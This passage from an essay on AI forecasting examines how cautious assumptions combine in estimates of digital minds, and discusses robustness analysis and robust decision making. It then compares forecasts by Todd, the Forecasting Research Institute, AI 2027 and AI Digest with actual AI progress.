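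An error in one factor also carries through to the final estimate. Shiller calculates the computation needed to run Llama-3 405B, a larger language model, as two operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, at 100 tokens a second. That comes to 8.1 × 10¹³ operations per second, but he gives 8 × 10¹⁴. Using his figure would give about a tenth as many minds in every scenario.

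His other method adds up the likely demand for virtual friends, AI employees, game characters and other uses. It gives a median of 1.34 billion digital minds in 2050 and a mean of 12.1 billion. The mean is nine times as high because unlikely scenarios with enormous numbers of digital minds, mainly simulated people and replacements for office workers, raise it. A planner who followed Nichols and Zeckhauser's advice to use expected values would be planning mostly for those scenarios.

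This method also has a high estimate of 91 billion, which Shiller's summary labels "97.5%". He got it by adding the 97.5th percentiles of all the categories. Averages can be added however the categories are correlated, but percentiles usually can't. Unless demand for every use rises and falls together, the chance of exceeding 91 billion is probably much smaller than 2.5%. Adding cautious estimates can therefore compound the caution, just as multiplying them can.

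Shiller concludes that compute probably won't be a hard limit on the number of digital minds. We can test this with his highly conservative compute scenario and his median demand. Running 1.34 billion minds at once would take 1.8% of the world's AI compute on the small-model figure, but 13 times the world's total on the human-brain figure. If digital minds could use at most 10% of all compute, there would be enough only if each mind needed no more than about 7.7 × 10¹² operations per second. That is more than five times the small-model figure but less than a hundredth of the human-brain figure. The real limit would be looser because many of these minds would be idle most of the time (Shiller assumes that a virtual friend is active for six hours a week). Still, whether his conclusion holds in the "highly conservative" scenario depends mostly on how much compute each mind needs, which the label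 doesn't cover.

### When every version shares a mistake

However cautious the inputs are, the formula that combines them may be wrong. For instance, if every version of a research model lets more thinking make up for missing experiments, a forecaster who lowers the growth rates still won't discover that experiments are the bottleneck. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that her model has the right structure. If it does, a claim based on it has a 99.5% chance of being true, and if it doesn't, the claim has a 30% chance, which makes the overall chance about 86%. More cautious inputs could raise the 99.5% to nearly 100%, but the overall chance would still be about 86%.

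To reduce this risk, forecasters can check whether models with different structures support the same claim, a method philosophers of science call *robustness analysis*. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, proposed that biologists study a problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify the problem in different ways. If the models give similar results, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He used three models to argue that species evolve to live in a broader range of conditions when their environment is uncertain. The first allowed only separate types of environment, the second allowed a continuous range, and the third included simple genetics.

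Levins also gave an example of misleading agreement between models. In a standard equation for population growth, a population that breeds faster has a smaller average size. Another biologist had found the same result in a very different model with many predators and prey. Levins traced the agreement to the fact that, in both models, a higher breeding rate also happened to make overcrowded populations crash faster. In the standard equation, the result reverses once something else kills a fixed proportion of the animals. If the environment can support 1,000 animals and predators remove 10% a year, a population with a growth rate of 0.2 settles at 500 and one with a growth rate of 0.5 settles at 800.

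Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, doubted that agreement among models is evidence at all. As Weisberg (2005) summarises their argument in *Robustness Analysis*, if we know that at least one of the models is true, whatever they all imply must be true. If we know that they are all false, or don't know whether any is true, what they all imply may still be false. Scientists mostly use robustness analysis when every model is a simplification and therefore false, so the first case seldom arises.

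In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) answered that observation does play a part, both when scientists choose the assumption the models share and when they test the predictions. Weisberg develops this reply with predator-prey models. In the simplest one, the average ratio of predators to prey is r × b/m, where r is the prey's growth rate, b is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring, and m is the predators' death rate. A pesticide that harms both species lowers r and raises m, so the ratio falls and prey become relatively more common. If r falls from 1 to 0.8 and m rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the ratio drops by 43%.

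The simplest model also predicts that both populations will rise and fall forever. That prediction disappears when modellers add a limit on prey numbers, but the pesticide result remains. It also remains when they limit how much each predator can eat. Modellers can then look for the part of the structure that produces the result in every version, and for conditions that would stop it from doing so. They conclude that the result follows if this structure is present and nothing interferes.

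Weisberg accepts that agreement among the models doesn't confirm this statement. He thinks the confirmation comes from the past success of similar mathematics in describing similar systems. A scientist who applies the statement to a real case must also show that the structure is present there and that no other cause overrides it.

On this account, agreement among forecasts is evidence for a claim if the models differ in the assumptions people doubt and there are separate grounds for trusting the assumptions they share. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the models' errors overlap. Suppose a claim starts with an even chance of being true, and each of three models supports it 90% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false. If their errors are independent, support from all three raises the chance to 96%. If they always err together, support from all three raises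 it to 75%, the same as support from one.

AI forecasts often share assumptions, so they are less independent than their number suggests. Whitfill and colleagues forecast time horizons, while MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast technological progress, but both use the same form of growth equation from economics. Agreement between them would therefore not be evidence for the equation. Trend extrapolation does not use that equation, so it offers a better check. But it still assumes that past growth is a guide to the future, and forecasters have only a few years of AI data to support that assumption.

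### Searching for the combinations that matter

A planner can test a plan under many combinations of assumptions instead of choosing one. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (RAND, 2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, sets out a way to do this, now known as *robust decision making*. The planner runs the tests on a computer, looks for what the failures have in common, revises the plan to deal with them, and tests it again. The aim is a plan that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures, even if another plan would do better in the future she considers most likely.

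Suppose a government wants an agency that could check the treatment of up to one billion digital minds running at once in 2050. Shiller's five compute scenarios, five shares, and three of his figures for compute per mind give 75 combinations. The third figure, 10¹⁴ operations per second, is for the parts of the human brain involved in thinking.

| Compute per mind | Combinations with more than one billion minds |
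|---|---|
| Human brain (10¹⁵) | 6 of 25 |
| Thinking parts of the brain (10¹⁴) | 10 of 25 |
| Small language model (1.4 × 10¹²) | 18 of 25 |

The agency would be too small in 34 of the 75 combinations. These include 14 of the 15 in which a small model is enough for a digital mind and compute reaches at least the moderate scenario, but only one of the 15 in which a mind needs as much compute as a human brain and the share is at most 0.1%.

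The government can use this pattern to revise the plan. For instance, the agency could start by checking individual systems, then switch to checking each type of system once researchers had good evidence that small models were enough. The planner would test the revised plan against the same combinations and add new ones that target its likely weak points, such as the number of systems growing too quickly for the agency to switch in time.

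A single conservative case would have been much less useful. Too many digital minds would put the plan at risk, so the conservative case would use high values for compute and the share and a low value for compute per mind. At those extremes, the agency would have to check 220 trillion minds and would obviously fail. The government wouldn't learn which assumption mattered most or what to watch for.

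As with other sets of scenarios, the count of 34 failures out of 75 isn't a probability. All 75 combinations also use the same formula, so the search can miss a structural error just as a single case can. Adding models with different structures would help, if researchers can devise them.

A forecaster who is testing a factual claim rather than a plan can still run the search, which finds the combinations of values at which the claim stops holding instead of a single break-even value. In the four-factor example, suppose the claim needs a twentyfold product. If any one factor falls to its tenth percentile and the others stay at their medians, the product is 40 and the claim holds. With two factors at their tenth percentiles, the product is just over 20 and the claim barely holds. With three, the product is about 10 and the claim fails. Readers can then judge the claim by how many factors they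 expect to fall that low, for instance because of an investment crash.

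## How cautious forecasts have compared with events

Since 2022, AI systems have done better on benchmarks than most forecasters expected, including forecasters with excellent records on other subjects. Predictions about AI's effects on companies, jobs and public opinion have a more mixed record, and some of the boldest forecasts predicted faster change than has occurred.

### Todd's review

Benjamin Todd published the first version of *Will we have AGI by 2030?* in March 2025. In October 2026, he compared his own and other people's forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders had been a little too optimistic, as what they expected within six months usually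 took six to 18 months.

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records of forecasting geopolitical events. Most of those on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

Todd's 2025 article gave rough estimates of what would happen by the end of 2026 if the trend continued. He now judges that about three of these estimates were on track and three or four were too slow. He also made formal forecasts as a member of the panel, which he joined in August 2025.

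| Question | Todd's forecast | Latest figure in his review |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% in September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, 2027 | 12% | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion a year | $100 billion in July 2026 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |

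He counts two forecasts as misses, both much too slow, and three as within his stated range. But the last three rows concern dates that were still in the future when he wrote, and he concedes that the revenue forecast may prove too high.

Reviewing forecasts early also makes his conclusion that "almost everyone was too slow" look a little better supported than it is. The best score on a benchmark can only rise, so a forecast for December that is too low can be proved wrong in any earlier month, while one that is too high can't be proved wrong until December. Suppose five of ten forecasts will turn out too low and five too high. A reviewer in October might find that scores had already passed three of them, but could not yet count any as too high. Even so, a forecast of 32% is too low when the score is already 94%.

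Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the faster trend and the older one. His forecasts erred because the faster trend continued. Like Cotra's assumption about algorithmic efficiency, the halfway numbers put a cautious adjustment inside a central case.

He had also thought of progress in percentage points, although steady progress tends to multiply low scores rather than add a fixed number of points. A score that doubles every six months rises from 2% to 8% in the first year and to 32% in the second. Someone who saw the first year's change as a gain of six points might expect only 14% after the second.

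The largest error concerned mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences answered a survey question about when AI would solve an important unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, although mathematicians may need years to validate the result. Todd had given a 7% chance of AI solving one by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight.

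### The Forecasting Research Institute's scores

The Forecasting Research Institute has a longer record than Todd's. In 2022 it put 172 questions to 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By 2025, it could score 38 of the questions. The next table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, gives the probability that each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

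| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (long reading passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these are probabilities of progress at least that fast, the superforecasters' numbers imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four outcomes would happen, assuming they were independent. But they were not independent, because better language models helped with all four. If the outcomes were as closely linked as the numbers allow, the chance of all four would have been 2.3%. The superforecasters still missed badly, but their four errors are closer to a single error than to four separate ones.

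The same participants were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not underestimate progress in every technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual members of both groups failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it did not clearly beat the trend.

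In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

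The miss is real, though a little less dramatic than it looks. The benchmark's problems change over time, and a later set might produce lower scores, but the institute will count at least 33% because a model has already reached it. A reader's comment on the post points out that this set had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' 14% therefore amounts to about two problems, and they were wrong by three. With so few problems, a model whose true success rate was anywhere between about 15% and 58% could plausibly have solved five. (Todd's 53% presumably comes from a different set.)

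In April and May 2026 the institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public to predict the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. We can compare these forecasts with what different doubling times would give over the 255 days from 20 April to the end of the year.

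| Doubling time | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months (the trend from 2019 to early 2025) | 3.4 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 5.8 hours |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 10.9 hours |

Experts and superforecasters answered almost exactly as if the old seven-month trend had returned. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In under three weeks, the record had grown by nearly nine-tenths of what the median expert expected by December, measured in doublings. The record had still not passed the forecast in September, when 80,000 Hours put the best models at about three hours, though by then METR's existing tasks could no longer measure them well.

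People who study AI full time have made similar errors. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who built Bio Anchors and now works at METR, forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Her 24-hour median was above the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, because she had allowed for the faster recent trend continuing. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the figure would exceed 100 hours by December.

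Because the 12-hour estimate was so noisy, Cotra relied more on individual tasks. The suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model completed 14 of them at least some of the time, though only four reliably.

Predictions of how soon AI will match the best human forecasters have also differed. The forecaster Nate Silver predicted 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen one to two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025). By July 2026 the institute thought AI had probably matched the best human forecasters on ForecastBench, its own test of predictions about real events (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

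Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* raises objections to the benchmark: the superforecasters' answers all date from 2024, many questions depend on plentiful data, and AI developers can enter repeatedly.

A separate contest on Metaculus uses current human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 1 December that ten professional forecasters had beaten a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points. Even if AI remains slightly behind, Silver's range now looks far too slow.

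### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027* contains many dated, numerical predictions, so readers can check how far it ran ahead of events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares its figures for 2025 with what happened and gives each a pace. A pace of 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. For instance, the scenario has AI companies reaching valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, which by those dates alone is a pace of about a third.

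Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at roughly 0.65. They got between 0.58 and 0.66 when they grouped the predictions by category, but averaging all the individual predictions gave a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. They consider the second method a worse indicator. In July 2026, after more data came in, they revised the overall pace to "more like 75%". Todd cites a later range of 70–90%.

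The individual results vary widely. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, by mid-2025, but the best score rose only from 72% when the scenario was written to 74.5%. Revenue exceeded the predictions. OpenAI reached about $20 billion a year, compared with a predicted $18 billion. By September 2026 Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, while the scenario had predicted $38 billion for the largest company.

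For time horizons, the result depends on which version of the forecast Lifland and Kokotajlo grade. Events moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team published, which contained an error. The estimated boost that AI gives to research also fell behind the forecast, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo lowered their estimate of its starting size.

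A pace below 1 delays the forecast dates. *AI 2027* describes AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that at a pace of 0.65, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The same calculation at 0.75 gives roughly August 2027 to November 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect further delay because growth in training compute and staff should slow, and their model moved the dates at the 0.65 pace to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

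As Todd notes, *AI 2027* is a modal forecast, meaning that it describes the single most likely course of events. Progress can run ahead of a two-year schedule by at most two years, but delays can last for decades. Most of the probability therefore lies on the slower side of that course, and a somewhat slower outcome was to be expected. A pace of 0.75 times the forecast is a small error compared with those in the panel's mathematics and programming forecasts, which were too low by a factor of two or more.

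Forecasts from company leaders are harder to score because they are often loose remarks. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small public website, had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026. The one success was the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. The four failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so its success rate of one in five probably understates how well leaders forecast in general. It also grades a prediction that comes true a few months late the same as one that never does, which is partly why Todd's judgement of the leaders is much more favourable.

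Metaculus forecasters have been predicting the date of the first "weakly general" AI system for years. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the community's prediction in early 2020. The question was still open after that month passed. In 2025, one copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* gave a median of 12 November 2027, and another gave 21 October.

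Copies of Metaculus question lists from 2026 show different forecasts. For the less demanding question, one list shows 3 September 2027, slightly earlier than the previous forecast, and another shows August 2028, about ten months later than the previous forecast. For the more demanding "general AI" question, the 2025 median was July 2032, and the 2026 copies show November 2030 and October 2032. It is therefore uncertain whether the Metaculus community became more cautious.

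Even a clear move to a later date would be weak evidence of growing doubt. Forecasters have to rule out each date that passes without the event, and this alone makes the median later. If the event has a constant 25% chance of happening each year, the median is always 2.4 years away, so it moves a year later with every uneventful year. A community that keeps its median near late 2027 as 2026 goes by has become more confident that the event is close.

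Some researchers grew more cautious in 2025, but the shift didn't last. After the release of GPT-5 that year, Ryan Greenblatt cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15% (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Redwood Research, 2025). By April 2026, other forecasters were moving the opposite way. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that coding had advanced faster than the team expected, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. In August, Lifland and colleagues brought their dates forward slightly again. Someone comparing cautious and bold forecasts after the summer of 2025 would therefore have reached a different conclusion from someone comparing them the following spring.

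### Benchmarks and effects in the world

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest surveyed 421 people, mostly readers of its newsletter and followers on X, for predictions about both AI benchmarks and practical effects at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
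|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
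| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

(Two starting scores appear where OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering.)

AI Digest's respondents predicted benchmark scores well. They were almost exactly right about FrontierMath. Todd, one of the more bullish members of the institute's panel, later predicted a lower score on it for a date a year further on. Some groups of forecasters have therefore underestimated AI more than others. AI Digest's respondents were unusually enthusiastic, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. But those with such short timelines predicted no better than the other respondents.

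Respondents did worse on the practical questions. They expected public concern about technology to grow much more than it did, and they underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, since the three companies' revenue was already about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents also extrapolated that revenue would double or triple each year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, far short of the outcome.

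If growth continued at that rate, the $100 billion that Todd reports for July 2026 would become about $190 billion by December. That is more than twice the $90 billion that superforecasters expected for OpenAI and Anthropic, but less than Todd's own forecast of $225 billion.

Cautious forecasts have been most accurate about the economy as a whole. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and he sees none. People who expected rapid progress mostly made the same forecast, so its success doesn't help much in choosing between forecasters. The share of work done with AI help has also changed gradually. Most of the panel expected 4% at the end of 2025, about the same as a year earlier, and the actual figure was 5.7%, only 1.4 times the forecast.

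*AI 2027* also described adoption lagging behind capability, with computer-using assistants struggling to find regular users in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo judge that description correct. METR's trial of model-designed evaluations and Naam's data from inside OpenAI suggest that the cautious view has held up better on research without human help than on mathematics.

Like Naam, Epoch AI worries in its review that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks. RE-Bench tasks, for example, give quick, clear feedback and mostly involve one job at a time, whereas real AI research involves huge codebases and many jobs in parallel. The review also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Revenue is a large exception, because customers were evidently willing to pay for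 the systems sooner than even enthusiasts expected.

Cautious forecasts have to be judged separately for each kind of claim. Predictions of slow progress on FrontierMath were badly wrong, while predictions of little change in GDP were right, though the people who made them might all have called themselves AI sceptics.

### How much the record can support

Nearly all the recent misses come from one short period and one technology. Scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro rose, and METR's time horizons lengthened, because companies trained better reasoning models. A forecaster who did not foresee those models would be wrong on all three measures. Misses on more benchmarks of the same kind would therefore add little independent evidence.

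Earlier forecasts do not clearly fit a general rule that experts underestimate AI. A 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred, according to Open Philanthropy (2023). In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander credits the 352 AI researchers who answered a 2016 survey with predicting the AI revolution that surprised everyone else.

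The choice of questions also affects how forecasts compare with events. Benchmark designers want problems that current models mostly fail but might soon solve, since a test on which every score stays at zero teaches little. Forecasting organisations then pick the benchmarks that people are watching, which are usually those where scores have started to rise. A sample chosen this way will contain more rapid rises than a random sample of the things people would like AI to do. Forecasters can allow for this, as some of AI Digest's respondents did when they argued that scores tend to climb quickly once they leave the bottom of the scale.

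It is also unclear how well accuracy on one-year questions predicts accuracy on longer ones. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on the long-term risks. The participants' forecasts for 2030 will provide a better test.

These exercises mostly score best guesses, so none of them directly tests conservative cases. A long run of outcomes on the same side of a forecaster's medians is evidence of bias, but outcomes should usually exceed a lower bound. Cotra regretted her median of 24 hours, but her 20th percentile of 15 hours worked as a lower bound. Claude Mythos Preview passed it within months, and outcomes should exceed a 20th percentile by the deadline in four cases out of five. The panel's median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was 14%, and the actual score was 33%. If 14% had been the panel's tenth percentile,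 that score would have been no reason to criticise the forecast.

Scoring lower bounds takes many forecasts. Suppose a forecaster publishes ten, calls each a tenth percentile, and every outcome lands above its bound. If her label is accurate and the outcomes are independent, the chance of this result is 35%. If her bounds are really 25th percentiles, and so much less cautious than she claims, the chance is 6%. Ten successes would then be fairly good evidence that she labelled her bounds correctly. But if one burst of progress raised all ten outcomes together, they provide little more evidence than a single success. The chances are then about 90% and 75%, too close for her record to show much about whether her label is accurate.
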